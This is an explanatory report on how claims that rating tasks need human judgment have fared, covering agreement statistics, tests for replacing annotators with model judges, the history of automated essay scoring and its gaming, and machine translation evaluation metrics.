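# The track record of claims that evaluation tasks require human judgment

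## What it means to say a judgment needs a human, and how the claim is tested

A rater is a person or program that assigns a score, label or preference to a piece of work. Teachers who grade essays, bilingual readers who score translations and moderators who decide whether a comment is abusive are all raters. For about sixty years, people have argued that a machine cannot do one or another of these jobs because it requires human judgment. In a recent example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that it was extremely hard to write a rule-based program to assess chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. It also called the usual metrics, formulas that score a text by its overlap with a reference answer, "ineffective" for the purpose. People could do the job, but they were slow and expensive. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues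 gave the job to GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, it agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with one another.

A claim that an evaluation task requires human judgment is a forecast, even if nobody phrased it as one, so we can date it and check it. We can check how long each claim stood before a machine reached human parity, meaning it agreed with human raters as well as they agreed with one another on a stated test. We can also check which claims still stand and whether those have anything in common. The answers matter now because developers and governments must decide which parts of testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour they can leave to other AI systems, and the arguments for keeping people in those jobs resemble the older arguments about essays and translations.

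### Accuracy, validity and authority

"This judgment needs a human" can mean several different things, and the meaning decides what would count as evidence against it.

An accuracy claim is that a machine cannot match human verdicts. The chatbot claim was an accuracy claim, and it failed because a different kind of machine arrived, the model judge, which is a large language model instructed to score or compare outputs. Nobody fixed the overlap formulas, and what Zheng and colleagues wrote about them may well still be true. An accuracy claim about every possible machine is much stronger than one about the programs available at the time, but the two are easy to confuse.

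A validity claim is that agreement between a machine and human judges does not show that either is measuring the right thing. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) make this claim about model judges in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, using measurement theory, a framework from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it reflects the intended concept. A correlation between machine and human scores establishes only convergent validity, which is only as good as the human scores. Their example is SummEval, a widely used set of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. Its annotators rated "fluency" from 1 to 5 using a given definition. Of three later papers that tested model judges on fluency, one kept the definition, one replaced it and one gave none, and the scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100.

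In the same dataset, three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model judge with each panel. The judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, which is the difference a benchmark of summarisers is meant to measure. The experts had seen one another's first-round scores and the crowdworkers had not, so the cause of the split remains open. Both panels were reliable, so a researcher with access to only one would have had no warning that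 the other would give a different result.

An authority claim is that a person ought to make the judgment or be accountable for it, however accurate the machine is. A student who fails an exam may want a human examiner to have read their answers and taken responsibility for the mark, even after learning that the marking program errs less often than human examiners. Agreement statistics are irrelevant to that demand, which would be dropped only if law or custom changed.

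These three names are this report's own, because the literature has no settled terms for the distinction. Actual objections often mix the kinds. Someone whose accuracy claim has failed can then argue from validity or authority, sometimes legitimately, but a fair record has to score the original claim.

### Counting agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often two raters give the same verdict. The raw percentage misleads, because two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Suppose two people label 100 comments as toxic or fine:

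| | Rater B: toxic | Rater B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: toxic | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater A: fine | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each calls 30% of comments toxic. If each had scattered those labels blindly, both would have said "toxic" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the comments and "fine" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

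κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A program that labeled every comment fine would agree with either rater 70% of the time but have a kappa of exactly 0. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) sets out the customary Landis and Koch scale, on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". Researchers usually want a kappa above 0.67 before they draw conclusions from labels, and the two raters above fall below that even though they agree 80% of the time.

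The correction also affects the results for chatbots. The 2023 finding of parity between GPT-4 and people relied on one way of counting agreement. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that human raters on MT-Bench, the question set from the opening example, had a raw agreement of 0.827 but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478. Alpha is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters and missing labels. In the same comparison, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.671 raw and 0.396 by alpha, both lower than the human figures.

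Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is wrong for ordered scores: a 4 against a 5 is a smaller quarrel than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa charges each disagreement by the square of its distance. On a scale with k points,

κw = 1 − [Σ w(i,j) · O(i,j)] / [Σ w(i,j) · E(i,j)], where w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here O(i,j) is the share of items to which one rater gave i and the other j, and E(i,j) is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. The quadratic weights penalize near misses very little. For example, two teachers might mark essays from 1 to 6, use every mark equally often, and differ by exactly one point on every essay, swapping 1s with 2s, 3s with 4s and 5s with 6s. Their plain kappa is −0.20, but their quadratic weighted kappa is 0.83. Raters can therefore have a high weighted kappa while constantly disagreeing by a small amount,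 and whether that matters depends on where the pass mark falls.

### Why human agreement is a poor ceiling

A program can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If two raters are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, they agree 82% of the time, because both are right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). A program that is always right would agree with each rater 90% of the time, because only the rater's errors would cause disagreement.

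By the same arithmetic, a machine that is right 90% of the time and errs independently agrees with each rater 82% of the time. This is human parity, which in this example means only that the machine is as good as one ordinary rater. A tester who treated a single rater's labels as ground truth, or the correct verdicts, would measure a 10% error rate for a perfect machine.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used simulations to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators labelled items noisily by a shared rule, and a simple statistical model learned from their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35 because it had averaged out their noise. The model lost this advantage when enough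 of the information the annotators were using was hidden from it. The paper also cites a 2017 survey by Boguslav and Cohen, which found 20 real systems that beat the human agreement figure.

Researchers can sometimes show that a machine is more accurate than its raters even without knowing the true answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that, for a large panel whose members tend to be right on the same items, the raters' average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average pairwise agreement. In the example above, that limit is √0.82, or about 0.906, just over the true 0.90. The machine's agreement with the majority label gives a lower limit on its accuracy. If that lower limit exceeds the raters' upper limit, the machine is more accurate than the average rater. The lower limit depends on the assumption that, where the majority is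 wrong, the machine chooses the right answer more often than it repeats the majority's wrong one. This is a strong assumption for a model that learned from the same sort of people, because it may have learned their mistakes.

An unequal comparison can also make a model look better than human raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three datasets from software engineering. In one, nine students had rated 124 snippets of code for readability. The model judge Mistral Large agreed with the median rating at an alpha of 0.28, while the students agreed with each other at 0.23, so the model appeared to do better. But a median is a steadier target than any individual's ratings. Comparing each student with the median of the other eight raised the human figure to 0.40, although the reversal on this small set was not statistically significant. Newer models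 did worse, with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all falling significantly below the matched human figure in all nine whole-dataset comparisons.

A claim of superhuman judging deserves suspicion if it rests on hard cases alone. Selecting items on which raters disagree lowers their measured agreement by construction, so almost any outsider looks good by comparison. When He et al. put a held-out human in the machine's place on disputed code summaries, that human "beat" the panel by about as much as GPT-4-turbo had. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same pattern, with models that are weak on clear cases outscoring people on unclear ones.

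### A formal rule for replacing an annotator

None of these coefficients determines when a model may replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no rule for deciding this.

1. At least three people label a sample of roughly 50 to 100 items, and the model labels the same items.
2. The tester sets one person aside and measures, item by item, how closely the model's label matches those of the remaining people, and how closely the absent person's label does. For categories the measure is the share of matches; for numerical scores it is the typical size of the error.
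3. The tester computes the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the absent person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A t-test checks whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the fact that the model is cheaper. The authors suggest 0.2 where the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
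5. The tester repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests at once. If the model wins against at least half of them, it passes.

The authors applied the rule to six models from 2024, two of which could not process images and so sat out two datasets. With a plain instruction and no worked examples, the results were these:

| Dataset | Task | Human annotators | ε | Models that passed |
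|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support in chatbot replies to queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Compare two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Label sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
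| SummEval | Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Infer a review's star rating | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

Adding four worked examples to the instruction let some models pass the test on SummEval, bringing the total to nine of ten datasets. No model passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had reached parity with humans by raw agreement two years earlier.

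The verdicts depend heavily on ε. In the first version of their paper, Calderon and colleagues found that the four models they examined failed nearly everywhere when this allowance was below 0.05 and passed nearly everywhere when it was above 0.3. The rule can therefore settle whether a model is good enough only after someone sets a price for human labour. The rule also takes the panel as its standard. They prove that, for categories, the ideal judge under their rule always returns the majority vote, so a model that correctly disagreed with the majority would score lower for it.

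The statistics also assume that the same people label the whole sample, which is not the case in many real projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. It draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's, and measures whether disagreement among the three labels grows by more than a tenth. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset passed, and 95 did when each model had its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Results varied greatly by task. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness where people agreed with one another at 0.90. One set of photographs had known correct labels, so the test's results could be checked against actual accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a human annotator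 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. That is good evidence for the test, though it comes from a single dataset and an easy kind of question.

### Four dates

Each case in the record has up to four dates. The claim date is when a named person or body said in print that a machine could not or should not do the job. The parity date is when a machine matched humans on a published test. Routine use begins when an institution relies on the machine's verdicts in its ordinary work. The fourth date is when most of the human raters had gone. The lag is the time from claim to parity, or from parity to routine use.

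These dates can be years apart because they depend on different things. Parity on one question does not guarantee parity on another. On the skin-lesion images, models in the study by Calderon and colleagues could stand in for annotators on questions of colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, and a clinic needs all of them. An institution must also collect its own human labels before it can know that a published result holds for its material, and it has more reason to wait where a wrong verdict has serious consequences or human labour is cheap. Parity does not refute claims about validity or authority, and these can delay routine use indefinitely.

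Routine use can also come before parity. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted model judges before anyone had properly examined them. If so, model judges are in routine use for many tasks where they have yet to reach parity. Even an employer that dismisses most of its human raters may always need some, because every test described above needs fresh human labels to compare with the machine's. Using another machine's labels instead risks making the grading circular.

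## Grading student essays

In December 1964 Ellis Page, a researcher at the University of Connecticut who had once taught high school English, set up Project Essay Grade (PEG) to see whether a computer could grade school essays. By 1966 he was confident enough to publish an article on the "imminence" of essay grading by computer. The article was based on a test with 276 essays by high school students, in which a program that measured 32 features of the text reached a multiple correlation of 0.65 with the average human score (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, 2020).

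PEG did not read in any ordinary sense. Clerks typed each essay onto punched cards, and the program counted commas, apostrophes, spelling errors, words per sentence and so on. Multiple regression then found the weight for each count that brought the weighted sum as close as possible to the teachers' average:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₂x₃₂

The multiple correlation is the correlation between these predictions and the teachers' average. Its square is 0.42, so the counts accounted for about 42% of the variation in scores.

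Page used "trin" for an intrinsic quality that a reader cares about, such as apt word choice, and "prox" for something countable that tends to go with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. He wrote that nobody understood what went on in a teacher's head well enough to program it, so he settled for proxes, and most of the later problems with essay scoring follow from that choice.

Some of the measures that best predicted human grades look odd. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* found that, across 272 essays, the best single predictor was variation in word length (a correlation of 0.53), followed by average word length (0.51). Essays with more common words scored lower (−0.48). The program largely ignored word order, but it matched human graders on one test with pupils from one school. After learning from 138 essays, it marked 138 others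 alongside four teachers. The ten correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page headed the table "Which One is the Computer?" By May 1967 he had a version that he thought did better than the individual expert teacher.

### The objections Page listed himself

Page's 1966 article anticipated many of the objections critics would raise over the next half-century. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, quote three of these objections and trace each one up to 2020.

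Would the computer overlook the gifted, unconventional student? Page replied that such a student would fare little worse than with an average human reader, because readers disagree about originality too. He also ran a test. Thirty-two English teachers rated 256 essays for ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight teachers to each essay. The program's counts predicted creativity at 0.66 and mechanics at 0.64. Page then divided each figure by the square root of the teachers' own reliability, to estimate how the program would do against perfectly consistent judges:

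creativity: 0.66 / √0.72 ≈ 0.78

mechanics: 0.64 / √0.85 ≈ 0.69

The machine did better on creativity, the trait critics expected it to fail on, than on the other traits. This is good evidence about ordinary essays but not about brilliant ones, since one exceptional essay in 200 hardly changes a correlation. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani knew of no scoring system in use in 2020 that checked for originality.

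Page also asked whether a shrewd student could supply the proxes, the measurable features his program used as stand-ins for writing quality. Students have since repeated paragraphs, swapped in longer words and padded their arguments with stock phrases, and developers have added filters for each trick they discover. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani call this a "cat-and-mouse game" and give it as one reason why big tests often keep a human reader alongside the program.

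His third worry was subject matter, since a history answer has to make sense whatever its punctuation. By 2020 programs could score answers for content, but most compared an answer with others that people had already marked as good and did not check any facts.

Page's title called computer grading of essays imminent in 1966, but the forecast failed for a reason that had little to do with judging. Pupils wrote by hand, so someone had to type every essay before the machine could score it. Page put the project aside. "The world was not yet ready for it," he later told Viadero (1995), in *Magic Marker*. Haswell's *A Bibliography of Machine Scoring of Student Writing, 1962–2005* lists a January 1999 news report, 33 years after Page's forecast, that computers would help grade essays on the Graduate Management Admission Test, the entrance exam for business schools.

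### The program against panels of judges

Page revived PEG in the early 1990s, when computers had become common in schools. ETS gave his team 1,314 essays from Praxis, an exam for licensing teachers. The team trained the program on 1,014 of them. ETS collected marks from six judges for the remaining 300 and withheld them until the experiment was over. As Viadero reports, the program's scores correlated at about 0.88 with the six judges' average. They predicted that average better than pools of two judges, the number most large exams used, or pools of three.

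Some arithmetic shows how strong that result was. Viadero relates that Page and Petersen (1995), in *The Computer Moves into Essay Grading*, put the usual correlation between two essay judges at 0.50 to 0.60. Suppose it is 0.55. Standard test theory gives the reliability of the average of k judges as

reliability = 0.55k / (1 + 0.55(k − 1))

and the expected correlation between two separate panels as the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two fresh judges would then correlate with the panel of six at about 0.79, and three at about 0.83. It would take a second panel of six to reach 0.88.

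Several of the objections that Viadero collected would hold however closely the computer's grades correlated with human ones. Carl Bereiter, an education researcher in Ontario, said that the makers of the SAT, the American college entrance test, had found predictors of college success but never used them, because colleges disliked the message that using them would send to students. Sarah Freedman, who directed a writing research centre at Berkeley, said that teachers learn a lot from meeting to grade essays together. A student named Nicolas Wright got a high score for a grammatical essay arguing that an outdoor recreation club would expose children to rabid aardvarks and tsunamis. Page's team expected few candidates to risk this in a real exam, but Page still advised that at least one person look at every essay the computer graded, "at least for now".

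### The 2012 comparison of nine programs

In a 2012 study funded by the Hewlett Foundation, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine scoring programs, most of them commercial and one from Carnegie Mellon University, on more than 22,000 essays from six American states. They concluded that the programs could produce scores similar to those given by humans. Tom Vander Ark, a co-director of the project, said it "showed conclusively" that automated scoring was accurate (Education Week, 2012).

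Les Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went through the tables and disagreed. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects above all that the study measured people and programs against different things. It compared each human reader with the other reader, but each program with a "resolved score" that combined the two. These are the figures for quadratic weighted kappa, the agreement measure that forgives near misses:

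| Essay set | How the resolved score was set | Two readers | Median program | Range of programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of both readers | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.82 |
| 2, ideas and style | First reader alone | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First reader alone | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.69 |
| 3 | Higher of the two | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 |
| 4 | Higher of the two | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.81 |
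| 5 | Higher of the two | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.82 |
| 6 | Higher of the two | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65–0.81 |
| 7 | Sum of both readers | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.84 |
| 8 | Sum, with a third reader for some | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |

When the resolved score is the higher of two readers' scores, a program can benefit by learning to round up. Two readers might give an essay that deserves 3.4 scores of 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, and in three of those four cases the resolved score is 4. A program that always gives such an essay a 4 will look more reliable than a reader who honestly gives it a 3. On set 5, the two readers averaged 2.31 and 2.35, the resolved score averaged 2.51, and the programs' averages fell between 2.44 and 2.54.

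Programs gain a smaller advantage when the target is the sum of two readers' scores, because the sum is steadier than one reader's score. Only set 2 tested programs and readers on the same terms, and on that set the human reader had a higher weighted kappa than all nine programs. The results also depend on the statistic, since the median program beat the readers on five of the nine rows by weighted kappa but on only two by exact agreement.

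Perelman also objected that four of the eight sets were short answers that the states had marked for content, and he thought he could score one of them well by counting key phrases. He complained too that the researchers had removed paragraph breaks and run no significance tests on 405 measures. Shermis later told a reporter that major vendors had made the lack of significance tests a condition of taking part. Perelman found some support for the view that people were more reliable but called it inconclusive, which seems right because only one of the eight prompts allowed a fair comparison. The study does not establish that machines generally match human graders. PEG's result on the Praxis essays is better evidence, despite its smaller size, because the marks were hidden and there were six judges.

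### The petition and the teachers' statement

The best-known objections came the following year. By then a computer had been helping to grade the business school exam for about 14 years, and 46 years had passed since Page's table of indistinguishable judges. Professionals Against Machine Scoring of Student Essays (2014) is the reprinted text of a petition from 2013, which asked schools, colleges and legislators to stop using machine scores in high-stakes tests. "Computers cannot 'read,'" it declared. In April 2013 the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) approved a statement of its own, NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013). Their arguments are of different kinds:

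| Kind of claim | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Programs miss real errors and flag false ones (petition). They get worse as essays get longer (NCTE). They misjudge minority and second-language writers (both). |
| Validity | Programs reward surface features (both). Students can trick them (NCTE). Scores hardly correlate with later writing (petition). People match the machines because they are trained to score like them (NCTE). |
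| Authority | Machine reading takes away the purpose of writing and tells students that their work is not worth a person's time (NCTE). |

The petition also accused testing companies of blocking independent research. That charge fits none of the three kinds, but it matters to all of them because outsiders cannot check a program without access to it.

Both documents assert that computers cannot judge reasoning, evidence or clarity. This accurately described what the programs measured, but it was already weakened as a forecast about scores because programs had matched teachers' marks without judging any of those things. ETS's own research supported the complaint about particular groups of writers. It found that the ETS scoring program, e-rater, gave test-takers from mainland China over half a point more than human raters did on one essay in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance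 test for postgraduate study, and gave African American test-takers less than human raters did. Good average agreement can hide errors like these, which consistently affect the same groups.

NCTE's point about training is the most interesting, because here NCTE accepts that the scores agree and objects to the standard they are measured against. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe a 1961 study in which 53 readers from several professions were told to sort student essays by merit, using whatever hunches or preferences they liked. The readers fell into five groups, which gave most weight to ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. Testing organisations later wrote scoring guides, partly in response to findings like these, and trained their raters to follow them. Some of the agreement that a machine has to match therefore comes from the guide. That agreement is still useful, since an exam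 needs consistent marks, but matching it is a smaller achievement than the phrase "human parity" suggests.

### The nonsense generator

Perelman set out to show that the validity argument mattered in practice. In 2014 he and three undergraduates at MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in four weeks, meeting once a week. The program turns up to three keywords into pages of gibberish. One of its essays begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life."

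In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes submitting 38 of these essays to the GRE practice website, where e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. None scored below 4. Sixteen got a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long. Good prose had also scored poorly for being short. When Shermis, an advocate of machine scoring, ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs, it earned only 2s and 3s.

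In ordinary essays, long words and long paragraphs go along with good writing because fluent students produce all three. A program that has learned to score only such surface features will match human graders as long as that correlation holds. The BABEL generator produced essays that had these features but no meaning, and e-rater gave them high scores. This proved that e-rater could agree with people on essays written in good faith without detecting whether a text meant anything.

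The agreement figures could still be right despite the BABEL essays, because hardly any candidate hands in pure gibberish. A BABEL essay also might not have done well in the real GRE, where a person read each essay too. ETS had known for years that e-rater might be tricked. In a 2001 study, summarised in a bibliography hosted by Cal State LA, ETS encouraged writing specialists and software experts to try. A reporter at the *Dayton Daily News* tested e-rater in 2011 with an essay about shoe-eating television personalities. E-rater gave the essay a 6, and an English teacher gave it a 1.

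In 2018 ETS researchers published a detector for BABEL essays. Perelman replied that it solved the wrong problem, because students can't run BABEL in an exam hall but can memorise long words and pad their sentences. The updated e-rater still gave 5s to about three-quarters of the gibberish essays written for what was probably a teacher-licensing question.

### Rescoring in Texas

The dispute continues in Texas, where the education agency began using an automated engine in December 2023 to score open-ended answers on STAAR, the state's school tests. People review a quarter of the scores. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 requests to rescore reading answers in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. People do all the rescoring, and in 2026 they raised more than 13,300 scores. A computer had originally assigned 58% of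 those scores, and a person had assigned the other 42%.

The computer gave 58% of the scores that were raised on review, and people gave the other 42%. But if people gave only a quarter of the original scores, a score from a person was about twice as likely to be raised as a score from the computer.

That does not prove that the engine marks better than people do. The agency told Menchaca that its system applies human judgment "where it matters most". If that means people mark the answers that are difficult for the engine, their scores would need more correction even if they marked just as well.

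The requests are also not a random sample, because districts choose which scores to contest and have no reason to contest one that looks generous. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the surge in requests to superintendents hearing about automated scoring and the review process. Requests tripled in a year while corrections doubled, so the share of requests that raised a score fell from roughly three in ten to one in five. A higher second score also doesn't prove that the first was wrong, since two people marking the same answer will often differ. A clear answer would require people to rescore a random sample without knowing who or what had scored it first.

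The agency keeps using automated scoring because scoring by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. It stresses that its engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT, so the Texas figures are evidence about the older kind of program.

### Comparing essays in pairs

Unlike earlier automated graders, language models don't depend on a fixed list of counts. No More Marking is a British company that runs writing assessments for schools. According to Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, its staff spent a week in early November 2022 reviewing the state of AI and decided it was about ten years from being useful to them. The main obstacle was handwriting, as it had been for Page. By April 2026 they had been using AI judges for about a year.

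The company uses comparative judgement. A judge sees two essays and says which is better, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. In the simplest version, if essays A and B sit at positions a and b on the scale, the chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = e^(a−b) / (1 + e^(a−b))

Christodoulou and Wheadon report in *The black box of AI assessment* that when judging children's creative writing, two people choose the same essay about 85% of the time, and the AI agrees with people 82 to 83% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and judges err independently, those figures imply that a person is right about 92% of the time and the AI about 89%. The real gap may be smaller, because when Christodoulou, the company's director of education, looked into the biggest disagreements, she found that most came from people pressing the wrong button or misreading bad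 handwriting.

These are a company's figures for its own product. Christodoulou has tried and failed to think of ways to trick the AI judges, but she and her co-author still list gaming as a problem to work on, along with essays unlike anything in the training data. In their system, AI does 90% of the judging and people do 10%, which is enough for a person to see every piece of writing twice.

### Language models in universities

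Automated graders have done worse on university essays. The peer-reviewed test that drew the most attention in 2026 was *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026). It tested two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, on 50 first-year bioscience essays. Each version marked the essays under four conditions: with the marking guide alone, with the guide and all the essays in one continuous chat, with examples of human marks, and with human marks plus feedback.

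The human average was 66.1 out of 100. The model's average was higher in seven of the eight combinations, by up to 7.3 points, although one of those differences was not statistically significant. The models also used a narrower range of marks. On average, they gave about 16 points more than a person to an essay the person had marked at 50, and about 13 points less to one marked at 80. Giving the models examples of human marking helped only a little.

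Each essay had only one human marker. A mark of 80 from one person is partly good luck, and a second person would probably have given that essay somewhat less. Some of the apparent unfairness to the best and worst essays would therefore show up with any second marker. A second person's marks should still range about as widely as the first's, so single marking would not explain the models' narrower spread. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that single marks are unreliable and suggest comparing the models with a consensus of several markers.

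A larger study led from Cambridge found the same bunching in newer models. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* covers 761 psychology essays from three British universities, marked by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is how the models' combined mark compared with the official one:

| University | Same degree class | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
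| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The Cambridge kappa is close to what the researchers would expect between two human markers, so a university that ran only that test might have concluded that the models were ready. Bunching cannot fully explain the weaker results, because it leaves the order of the marks unchanged, and at Manchester Metropolitan the models ranked the essays quite differently from the markers. The models also gave slightly higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary. These are surface features, like Page's proxes, and they had almost no relation to the human marks.

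Agreement seems to depend a good deal on what the marker has to judge. Kay and colleagues cite studies that found reasonable agreement on short answers and very poor agreement on doctoral theses. *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with human markers on physics problems, essays and graphs. It concludes that a model's marks are valid to the extent that explicit criteria can determine the mark an answer deserves.

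The announcements of the two British studies differed in scope. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) made a claim about the models of that spring. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) made a broader claim, that generative AI "cannot replace humans" in marking. Claims that broad about essay scoring have a poor record. The evidence for this one came from two versions of one product, and the study itself allows that better marking guides and more sophisticated models might change the result.

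Better models would not satisfy everyone. OpRaise's advisory board agreed that people must keep final authority over marks however much AI a university uses, and some students in its focus groups said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. Christodoulou, whose company's AI judges nearly match its human ones, wants people involved because students should learn to write in ways that other people appreciate. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has ruled out AI as the sole marker in high-stakes assessments, according to *Beyond the Black Box*, a blog post by RM Compare, which sells assessment software. But by 2020 the Pearson Test of English was already scoring its candidates' essays by machine alone.

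## Rating translations

Unlike an essay grader, a person who rates a translation can check it against a source text. The rater asks whether the translation keeps the original meaning and whether it reads well. The ALPAC report, a 1966 review of machine translation for the US government, called these qualities fidelity and intelligibility. Researchers now call them adequacy and fluency, and a translation can have one without the other. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Non parliamo italiano" (we don't speak Italian) translated as "I don't speak Spanish!", which is fluent English but has the wrong meaning.

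The field's main contest is at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers have changed how they ask for ratings several times. Freitag, Foster and colleagues trace the changes in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). In 2006 the contest's own participants scored adequacy and fluency from 1 to 5. From 2008 to 2016 raters ranked competing translations, and from 2017 they scored each one from 0 to 100, a method called direct assessment.

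A single number leaves open what was wrong with the translation. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two European research projects, instead has raters highlight each error and give it a category and a severity. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, professional translators marked up to five errors per segment, usually a sentence, and a fixed formula turned the marks into a penalty:

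penalty = 5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors) + 0.1 × (minor punctuation errors)

A rater who marked "Spanish" as a major error, "I" as a minor one and the exclamation mark as a punctuation error would give the example above 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25, the maximum. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the systems well while keeping their ranking stable. WMT (2026) deducts 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one, so four minor errors equal one major error, compared with five in Freitag's formula.

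Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a quicker protocol. Raters highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, without classifying them by type, and then give the translation an overall score from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025 and kept MQM for the other two.

### BLEU

All of this is slow, and developers want a score every time they change a program. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". They presented it as a stand-in for skilled human judges when someone needed quick or frequent evaluations. BLEU compares a machine's translation with one or more reference translations by people, and counts how many of the machine's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference:

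BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's single words that appear in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four. A word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so repeating "the" beyond that doesn't raise the score. BP, the brevity penalty, stops a program from scoring well by translating only the easy words. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

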